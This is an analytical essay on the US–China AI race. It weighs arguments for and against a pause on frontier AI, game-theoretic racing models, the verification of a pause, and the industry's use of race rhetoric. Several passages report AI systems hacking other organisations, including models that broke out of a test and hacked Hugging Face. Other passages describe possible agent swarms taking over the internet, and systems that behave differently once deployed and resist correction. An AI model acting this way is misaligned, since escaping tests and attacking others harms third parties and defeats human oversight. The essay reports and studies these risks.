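Russia would lose far more than China if cooperation ended. Hamilton and Stent calculate that China provides 57% of Russia's imports, while Russia buys only about 4% of China's exports. They conclude that Russia could not have fought in Ukraine this long without military imports from China.

In AI, Russia would lose its main source of drone parts, its best hope of new chips for GigaChat, and equipment for making its own chips. Chinese exports of chipmaking machinery to Russia in 2024 and 2025 combined were more than 550 times those in 2021, but they started from almost nothing, so the increase reflects a change of supplier more than the growth of a large industry. Russia would keep any Chinese open-weight models it had already downloaded and could probably find ways to get new ones.

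P3 is clearly true of Russia's army, which Chinese goods have made much stronger. This is terrible for Ukraine and dangerous for Europe. But even with Chinese help, Russia still buys its AI hardware from others and lags behind in frontier models, so it is not about to win a race to AGI.

### Fear, sanctions and sovereignty

Russian officials worry about this dependence. In 2025 The New York Times obtained a classified document in which counterintelligence officers at the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, called China "the enemy". The officers warned that Chinese spies were after Russian defence expertise, sensitive technology and lessons from the war, according to Hamilton and Stent. Officers were to collect data from the Chinese messaging app WeChat and meet Russians who worked closely with China to warn them. They were also to avoid harming relations with Beijing or publicly referring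 to Chinese intelligence as a potential enemy.

The officers had good reasons for concern. Russia and China agreed in 2009 and 2015 not to launch cyberattacks on each other, but hackers linked to the Chinese state have continued to break into Russian companies and government bodies. These attacks increased sharply just after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The hackers have tried to steal information about drones, satellite communications and electronic warfare, all of which would help China develop military AI. In 2019 the Russian state arms company Rostec also accused China of copying its aircraft engines, planes and air defence systems.

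Chinese companies and banks fear American sanctions. Chinese exports of priority goods to Russia fell steeply in early 2024 after the US Treasury threatened secondary sanctions, and Chinese banks have delayed some Russian payments for weeks or months. This fear matters especially for AI because the Chinese companies with the best models and chips tend to have the most foreign business to lose. Hamilton and Stent report that Beijing has also restricted exports of its Loongson processors. They expect Chinese companies to take the skills or intellectual property they want from Russian partners and then continue without them.

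Both governments also want control over their own AI. Vedyakhin says that Russia bans anyone from putting confidential information into a foreign model, and that only Russian models should handle state data. He wants the country to have at least two or three original models for public services, health care and education, rather than "retrained foreign models". Such rules still allow Russian companies to buy Chinese chips or study Chinese research, but they make it much harder to build a shared national model, because each government would have to trust the other with its data or rely on software it did not fully control.

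### Dangerous without trust

This mistrust did not stop China from helping Russia fight the largest war in Europe since 1945, Christopher Walker argues in CEPA's *The China-Russia Meta Threat* (2026). He writes that most observers in 2016 would have found it unlikely or even outlandish that within a decade China would be sustaining a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that the two countries would work with Iran to mass-produce drones for it. He thinks even an analyst bold enough to predict this would probably not have believed that thousands of North Korean soldiers would join in. Walker blames a "failure of imagination" and urges democracies not to dismiss the partnership as a marriage of convenience, because such marriages can be flexible and last a long time.

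If Walker is right, present levels of AI cooperation are a poor guide to what would happen in a crisis. Russia relied on Chinese parts far more in 2023 than in 2021, because its invasion of Ukraine suddenly gave it a need that only China could meet. A war over Taiwan might give China a similar need for Russian combat data.

The commission's staff add that Russia's weakness can benefit China. They think Beijing is using Moscow's dependence to get military technology and battlefield lessons that Russia might otherwise have withheld. They accept that the relationship is one of "strategic alignment rather than mutual trust", but do not expect the friction to reverse its course. On this view, Putin may have to hand over Russia's data if China demands it in return for further support, even though the FSB may want to guard it.

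According to Hamilton and Stent, China bought Su-35 fighters and S-400 air defence systems from Russia before the 2022 invasion. This weakens the staff's use of them as examples of advanced weapons that Russia's wartime dependence has made it willing to share. The reported joint work on missile defence is better evidence, if the reports are accurate.

CEPA also warns against exaggerating the partnership. Walker notes that Russia and China had muted responses when the US attacked their partner Iran and intervened in Venezuela, another partner. Mathieu Boulègue, who wrote the chapter on military ties, thinks the Kremlin has little to gain from closer cooperation on military technology, because China is already eroding Russia's lead.

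In most of the past failures of imagination, observers underestimated how willing China was to help Russia with the factories, money and electronics it already had. To transform China's frontier AI, Russia would have to supply chips, money or researchers, and it has too few of them, however willing it becomes. Walker's warning is stronger for military AI, where Russia has something that China lacks.

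CEPA and the commission therefore support a broad form of P3, in which cooperation helps Russia fight, helps China's army learn about modern war and divides America's attention. Koffler's case against a pause depends on a narrower form, in which Russia brings China closer to winning a race in frontier models, because the pause applied only to the most powerful AI systems. There is very little evidence for the narrower form.

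## Whether a US pause would hand the lead to China

Because Russia adds so little to China's frontier AI, the case against a pause must rest on China alone. It depends on both the claim that America's rivals will not slow down if the US does (P4) and the claim that falling behind is worse than the risks a pause would reduce (P5). Koffler said little to support either claim, but other opponents of a pause have said more.

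### What opponents of a pause have said

Senator Mike Rounds, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, objected to the 2023 letter on the day it became news. He said the US would hold itself back while China carried on, unless China was "prepared to show evidence that they're going to do the same thing". Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense* also reports his fear that a pause could leave the US at a "six months to a year disadvantage". Rounds was more careful than Koffler, since he allowed for a pause if China could show it had joined.

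As a senator from Ohio, JD Vance was "inclined to agree" with Musk and Wozniak if they were calling for caution. In May 2025, when Vance was vice president, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control.

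At a Senate hearing in April 2023, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, said that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate, Fox News reported. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir was more worried about values, saying that China requires its generative models to "display socialist characteristics" and that it would be a serious problem if those models became the world's standard. His concern is which country's models the world adopts, and a halt in training would affect that only slowly, because American companies could go on selling the models they already had.

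Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the shortest version of P4 on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress). The same week, he gave an extreme version of P5, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). If nothing else mattered, no reduction in any other risk could justify a pause, so this version avoids the comparison that P5 requires.

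### Three kinds of pause

These objections apply to different proposals. The US can pause alone, pause together with China, or prepare to pause later by developing ways to verify and enforce a slowdown while its companies continue at full speed.

Bessent's objection that China won't stop applies to a unilateral pause, while Matheny's objection that nobody could verify an agreement applies to a coordinated one. Neither is a reason not to prepare for an agreement, and Matheny's is a reason to start, because an agreement would need better verification methods.

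The main objection to preparing concerns who would write the rules. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, thinks leading companies want regulation to hobble newer rivals. His suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies would probably help design any system for slowing AI down, though a government could limit the rules to the largest training runs.

A single company can also pause alone. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* concludes that this would achieve much less, because it would only change which company was ahead. According to Garekar, Sacks nevertheless wrote that the companies should slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening, and stop pretending they needed "anyone else's permission".

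In October, when an interviewer asked Bessent about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). In the same interview he said that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese". But if every leading American laboratory slowed down, the result would be the unilateral national pause he had ruled out a month earlier.

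### A six-month lead and a six-month pause

Suppose Chinese developers reach each level of capability six months after American ones. The US then pauses for six months and resumes at its old speed. If China keeps going at full speed, it catches up at the end of the pause.

The remaining lead is the original lead minus the progress China makes during the pause. For example, the US might pause for six months while China makes six months of progress. If the US started eight months ahead, the Commerce Department's estimate for one Chinese model, it would still be two months ahead. If it started three months ahead, the low end of Bessent's estimate, it would end up three months behind. The lead would shrink by at most six months in this example, so reaching the upper end of Rounds's range would require China to speed up or American companies to be slow to restart.

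China may not be able to keep up its full speed during a US pause, however, because its developers learn partly from American models. Bessent himself told Congress in September that Chinese firms distil these models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). If US developers paused, Chinese firms would gradually run out of American advances to copy.

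Suppose half of China's normal progress comes from its own research and half from copying, and that the progress from copying shrinks in proportion to the gap. In the first month of the pause, China makes a full month's progress and the gap falls from six months to five. In the second month there is only five-sixths as much to copy, so China makes 0.92 months of progress. After six months, the US is still 1.1 months ahead. When the US resumes, China at first has little new to copy, so the gap widens again.

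| Share of China's progress that comes from copying | US lead at the end of the pause | US lead a year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 0 months |
| Half | 1.1 months | 4.3 months |
| All | 2.0 months | 5.6 months |

Nobody appears to have measured the real share, and a follower could change it by investing more in its own research. But the difference between the rows is large. A unilateral pause permanently removes the lead over an independent rival but gives a rival that depends on copying a mostly temporary advantage.

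The result also depends on what the leading country does during the pause. The 2023 letter would have allowed most AI research to continue, and a country that spent the six months building data centres and improving its methods could move faster afterwards. But AI now does much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If this speeds up overall progress, a country that took the lead during a pause might use its better models to widen it.

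Even in the first row, nobody trains a more capable model than the best existing one during those six months, because China spends all of them catching up. A pause no longer than the US lead therefore stops the most advanced AI from improving anywhere in the world, even without China's agreement. The US would lose some or all of its lead, so the case for a unilateral pause depends on how much safer developers could make AI in six months.

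The US has already tried something similar on a small scale. In summer 2026 the government took two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and the Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after some of their systems hacked other organisations. In late September Trump still said that the US was "leading China by a lot", though the interruptions were short and the first affected the use of models rather than training.

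### When slowing down is the better choice

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) calls the problem "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Whether the US and China are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI. Suppose each country can slow down or race. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 100 points and the other gets 20. If both race or both slow, they stay roughly level and get 60 points each. But if either races, there is some chance that people lose control of AI, which gives both countries 0. Each country's expected score in that case is its points multiplied by the chance that people keep control.

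With a 10% chance of losing control, the expected scores are as follows, with the American score first:

| 10% chance of losing control | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **US races** | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

The US does better by racing whether China slows (90 against 60) or races (54 against 18). China faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get 54, although both would prefer the 60 they would get if both slowed.

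With a 50% chance, the scores change:

| 50% chance of losing control | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **US races** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

The US now does better by slowing if China slows (60 against 50), but it still does better by racing if China races (30 against 10). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate provided the other does. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

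Slowing together becomes the better choice once the chance of losing control is above 40%. At 40%, racing offers a 60% chance of 100 points, which is worth the same as a certain 60. If winning were worth only 70 points, the threshold would fall to about 14%. So P1, the claim that the race has a decisive prize, also supports P4. The more the two countries think they can gain by winning, the more danger they will accept before either prefers to slow down.

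Bessent's remark that "the Chinese won't pause" would be true in both games if China expected the US to race. In a stag hunt, reassurance can be enough to get both countries to slow down. With the scores in the second table, the US should slow if it thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, even complete trust gives each side more reason to cheat, so an agreement needs quick detection. If each country could spot cheating immediately and start racing too, a cheat would end up with about 54 points instead of 90 and would do better by keeping the agreement.

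Both sides also have to believe in the danger. If American leaders put the risk at 50% and Chinese leaders put it at 10%, China will race whatever the US does, and the US will then race too. In the Center for American Progress report, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's CSET, suggests the US could influence China considerably by honestly showing what it has observed. Her main example is the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the company.

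The scores are invented, and real governments disagree about the value of second place. The tables also treat each country as one decision-maker, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may compete with each other at least as fiercely as the US does with China.

### A model of racing and safety

Slowing down is not the only way to be careful. A developer can stay in the race and take more or fewer precautions, which is the choice that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled. They assume the following:

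- There are *n* teams, and one of them will be the first to build a very powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The higher *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
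- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra *ε* risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

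Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

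Lower enmity makes disaster less likely in every column, while extra teams usually make it more likely. Bessent's statement that "nothing else would matter" if China won corresponds to an enmity close to 1, the most dangerous value Armstrong and colleagues consider.

The model's most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when all the teams know each other's capability. The leader then takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead, so its safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 20% if the lead is 0.8 and 90% if the lead is 0.1.

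This gives opponents of a unilateral pause a better argument than any of Koffler's. If the US used up its lead in a pause and then resumed racing, the race would be closer and probably more careless than before. The argument is weaker if developers use the pause to find precautions that slow them down only a little, a possibility the model doesn't include.

The result also complicates verification, since inspectors who can tell whether a country has paused may also learn how capable its AI is. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend building trust, joint projects and agreements not to race to the bottom, and warn that secrecy can hinder these efforts. Their model leaves out time and governments, so its percentages are useful for comparing situations but are not forecasts.

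### Whether falling behind is the worst danger

P5 compares the harm of falling behind with the risks a pause would reduce. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence involves three dangers: being overtaken, war and loss of control. Testing P5 also requires asking whether a pause would reduce each of these dangers.

On being overtaken, they point out that at most one country can win and that it might not be the US. This is a weak argument for a unilateral pause, because a country that may lose at full speed is more likely to lose if it stops. It is a better argument for a coordinated pause. They also mention the view that spies could make any lead short-lived. If so, the US would gain less from being first but also suffer less from being second, and P5 would be harder to defend.

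A race could lead to war in several ways. Officials can count missiles but not AI capability, so both sides might think they would win. To react faster, each might let machines make more military decisions. And a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, particularly as many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues admit that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that the US and China are unlikely to attack each other's data centres as long as both have nuclear weapons.

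The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues reply that mistaken fears can also make governments quick to attack. A coordinated pause would probably calm such fears. A unilateral US pause would give China less reason to fear American dominance but give the US more reason to fear Chinese dominance.

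Loss of control is the most serious problem for P5, because it would harm the US even if the US won the race. Developers may give an AI system the wrong goal, or train it to behave well for reasons they do not understand, so that it behaves differently once it is in use. A system much more capable than people could then resist their attempts to correct it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or higher. Racing increases the danger because it gives developers less time for safety research and more reason to loosen restraints.

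Anyone who accepts P5 must therefore believe either that loss of control is unlikely or that Chinese dominance would be almost as bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. In the example above, accepting a 30% risk would be rational for each country, since racing against a rival that slowed would be worth 70 points instead of 60. But if both countries raced, each would end up with 42.

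One objection to a unilateral US pause is that China could cause the disaster instead. This objection gets stronger as China catches up. While China is behind, the most dangerous models are likely to be American, and a US pause gives everyone more time. Once the two countries are level, a longer pause would mainly shift the risk to Chinese developers, who might be more or less careful than American ones.

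Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger was a reason to race. A healthy lead, he wrote, would let the US "cash in" part of it later to do extra work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. That would mean slowing down while a rival continues, so his argument is about when to pause. He would wait until AI begins to improve itself rapidly, when a pause could be most useful.

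Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumes too much. China would have to let the US reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with acceptable losses. The lead would improve safety only if the US government cared enough about alignment to decide at some point to use the lead for it, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

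Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but ignorance also makes it hard to estimate the size of the danger, which P5 depends on.

Some people think sharing safety research would be easier than arranging a pause. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on either side would have harmed both. The Center for American Progress similarly wants the US and China to publish their research on alignment and control. It thinks the US might benefit from publishing even if China didn't, because the research could make Chinese models safer too. Sharing could reduce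 the American lead, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product, but it would probably reduce the lead much less than a six-month halt would.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

In 2023, Rounds and Matheny both raised a practical problem with a coordinated pause, and Anthropic, which wants the option of a pause, largely agrees with them. It says training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment with many other purposes, and that whoever secretly carried on could end up with the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Earlier systems for verifying arms control took decades to build, and Anthropic doubts there is that much time.

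Chinese researchers have raised similar objections. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that a company could announce a slowdown and keep improving its models internally. Eight American technology firms agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on classified military networks, where outsiders can see even less. By the time governments had negotiated a treaty, developers might have produced several new generations of models.

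The Fudan researchers add that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, so no agreement could cover everyone. This matters less for a pause at the frontier, because there are few frontier developers, and inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centres. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A short pause on the largest training runs should therefore be much easier to check than a permanent ban.

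Matheny's "close to impossible" may still be true today, but it is a weaker objection to an agreement several years from now if governments use the time to develop the tools.

### From Anthropic's report to Trump's refusal

In a report published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic said that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. It warned that AI might eventually develop its successors without human help, and that people could lose control of it. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Nobody could yet verify a pause, so this promise did not require Anthropic to slow down at the time.

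Researchers at Fudan University were suspicious of Anthropic's motive, because a warning about powerful AI could also advertise how powerful the company's own AI was. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public three days before the report, after investors valued it at $965 billion, and it released two new frontier models five days after the report. The researchers may be right about the motive, but the warning could still be true.

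The idea gained much more support after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

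The signatories are asking for preparation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The objection that China won't pause therefore doesn't address what they asked for.

The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws soon went further. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing their work. On 12 September Amodei proposed that companies slow down together, warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Garekar reports that Amodei wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the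 call.

Trump refused and called the fears a hoax. He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the US needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi in Washington, he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also opposed combining efforts with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Both remarks appear in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), originally from Al Jazeera. Within a week, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), he instead announced a voluntary accord with six large American technology companies.

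Trump's claim that the US is ahead "by a lot" weakens his case against a pause. If the lead is that large, the US could pause for a few months and still be ahead. A pause would hurt the US position most if the lead were only a few weeks, and in that case the US would have more to gain from an agreement that also stopped China.

### How China reacted

China's government did not welcome the idea either. On the day Trump said the US needed no guardrails except its president, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance. Forlini (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

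American officials object to a unilateral pause because it would help China, while the Chinese objection is that a coordinated pause would keep China in second place. Both can be right, because the objections apply to different proposals. The Chinese objection has a point, since if both countries stopped for six months, a six-month lead would still be six months when they resumed. China might therefore want something in return for a coordinated pause, such as looser export controls on chips.

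Beijing has also given some signs of interest. When he opened WAICO in July, Xi said countries should ensure that AI "is always under human control". Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published what many observers took to be China's conditions for talks: that the two sides distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and that the US show that any rules would bind its own companies too, for example by having outsiders audit them.

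The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to take part, because an out-of-control AI could threaten its rule and would most likely come from an American company that was rushing. This reading of Beijing's interests is plausible, but there is little public evidence that China's leaders share it. The Fudan researchers think that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily.

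### The US–China talks

The two governments had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials hoped to hold at least one dedicated round before Xi's visit to Washington in September and to set up a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. After many delays, the two sides fitted AI into trade talks instead.

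Stan reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed rogue AI agents and the danger that terrorists or other groups might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. During Xi's visit, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents.

Bessent described the dialogue in New York in November. The two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he expected them to alert each other to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

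The dialogue is an agreed mechanism, the second of the five levels of cooperation used above for Russia and China. It could make a later pause more practical, because officials who have compared safety tests and reported incidents to each other will know more about what they would need to verify. It provides little evidence about P4 because, as far as public reports show, neither government offered the other a verified, mutual slowdown at any of these meetings, so China has not had to accept or refuse one.

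## Race rhetoric as a guide to policy

The US and China compete in AI, but officials who think of this competition as a race do not necessarily make better decisions. Critics say that race framing mainly serves the companies that promote it, provokes the rivalry it describes, leads governments to give up safety rules, and encourages prejudice against Chinese people.

### Who gains from the framing

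The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang placed a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data and software to AI developers and the Pentagon. Transformer's history of how technology companies have used China in their lobbying opens with this advertisement and draws much of its material from a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim.

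A company seeking a weaker law or a government contract can expect opponents to accuse it of self-interest. But if it says that China will win otherwise, a politician who refuses the request appears to be helping a rival. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, used the argument in 2018, when he testified to the Senate about the misuse of users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He said that if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes his notes, which a photographer captured. They included an answer in case a senator suggested breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".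 Three years later, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that several competition bills threatened national security. Twelve former security officials signed a letter making a similar argument, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky, so the warning about China may not have caused the veto.

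OpenAI's March 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan went further, mentioning China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, in support of every proposal. The link to China is stronger for some proposals than for others. Building data centres faster would clearly help American developers stay ahead. OpenAI also wanted looser copyright rules for training data, which would help too, but it could pay for much of the same material.

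Other companies wanted public money, which AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes as a shift from deregulation to industrial policy. Scale AI and Palantir pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and the request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites private investment in 2024 of $109 billion in the US and $9.3 billion in China. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Wang's claim, though he may have meant government or military spending.

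Lobbyists against US competition and privacy laws were also wrong to suggest, as they often did, that Chinese firms faced no such rules. AI Now points out that Chinese regulators were taking tougher action against Alibaba and Tencent, and that China was writing data protection laws while the US still had no general federal one.

These arguments reached Congress partly because so many of the witnesses came from companies. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry, and Leach found that participants portrayed some other approaches to regulation as unworkable or even anti-American.

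None of this shows the companies are wrong about the race, and Wang may well have believed his warning. The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two research centres that influenced Biden's China policy, and the Chinese government gains whenever someone describes the race as an American invention.

Readers can learn more by asking whether a company would want the same policy if China had no AI industry. Facebook would have opposed its own break-up anyway, so senators learned little from Zuckerberg's warning. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is a less clear case. He told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries, but in September 2026 he proposed that companies slow down together. He still regarded China as a rival, so he evidently did not see the race as a reason to reject every restriction.

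### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. If American officials say they must dominate AI, Chinese officials may conclude that China will suffer if the US succeeds, and so spend more and share less. The Americans may then see the extra spending and secrecy as proof that China was racing all along.

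This is a form of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. A government acts to make its own country safer, but this makes another country less safe. The other government responds, and neither country ends up safer than before. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, which is often true of AI. A model that finds security holes can help its owner close them or exploit them, so a government that builds one purely for defence will still alarm its rivals.

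There is a little direct evidence that American talk of a race has this effect in China. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for a conference in summer 2025 when the White House published the Action Plan, with its opening line about a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting said this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it is plausible, because an official in Beijing who wants to slow AI down has to answer the same objection as one in Washington.

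China's reaction to American policy is much better documented. Abiri notes that Chinese firms responded to export controls by stockpiling chips and speeding up work on their own chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American measures lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. But Beijing would probably have responded in much the same way if Washington had imposed the same controls without mentioning a race.

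*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* comes close to isolating the effect of words. Researchers reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of either the AI competition with the US or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These users became more willing to share their personal data with private companies, probably because of nationalism. News of the rivalry can therefore make the public more willing to give up privacy for the sake of national companies. The experiment does not show whether it affects China's leaders in the same way.

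The main weakness of the self-fulfilment argument is that China's ambition in AI did not depend on American rhetoric. In 2017 it published its plan to lead the world in AI, and in October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that the country must "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, four years before the US restricted its chip supply. American rhetoric could still turn a broad technology competition into a race to AGI, which would be much more dangerous. But milder language in Washington will not stop Chinese leaders if they decide to race for their own reasons.

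*Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* considers how the US could reassure rivals that it will not misuse a lead in AI. It responds to the objection that this would help adversaries by arguing that the US itself would benefit, because a preventive war with a country nearly as strong would be extremely damaging even if the US won.

### The missile gap

The US has misjudged a race before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the US, a difference known as the "missile gap". Senator John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In 1961, satellite photographs helped show that the forecasts were badly wrong.

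| American estimate or later finding | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 estimate for 1960 | 100 |
| August 1958 estimate for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| September 1961 estimate of the current force | 10 to 25 |
| Number actually operational in 1961 | About 4 |

The missile gap was in America's favour, since the US already had several dozen ICBMs. The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build, but people treated it as a forecast of what the Soviets would build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Defense One made a similar mistake in a 2017 headline about China's target for 2025.

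Kennedy's administration learned in its first year that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, but it still expanded the American force, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By 1972 the Soviet Union had the lead that Americans had imagined in 1958, with about 1,600 ICBM launchers in service or under construction, compared with 1,054 for the US. One cause was the American build-up. Another was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Khrushchev had to withdraw missiles he had sent to Cuba partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

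The comparison with AI fails in several ways. American officials in 1958 feared the US was about to fall behind, while officials in 2026 say it is ahead. The public is closer to the mood of the 1950s. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Americans are three times as likely to think China is more advanced in AI as to think the US is, though many are unsure.

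China's AI capabilities are also easier to check than the Soviet missile arsenal was, because anyone with enough chips can download a leading Chinese open-weight model and test it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI does not yet involve as much secrecy as the nuclear arms race did. A mistake like the missile gap is therefore more likely to be about unreleased models or China's intentions than about models already in use.

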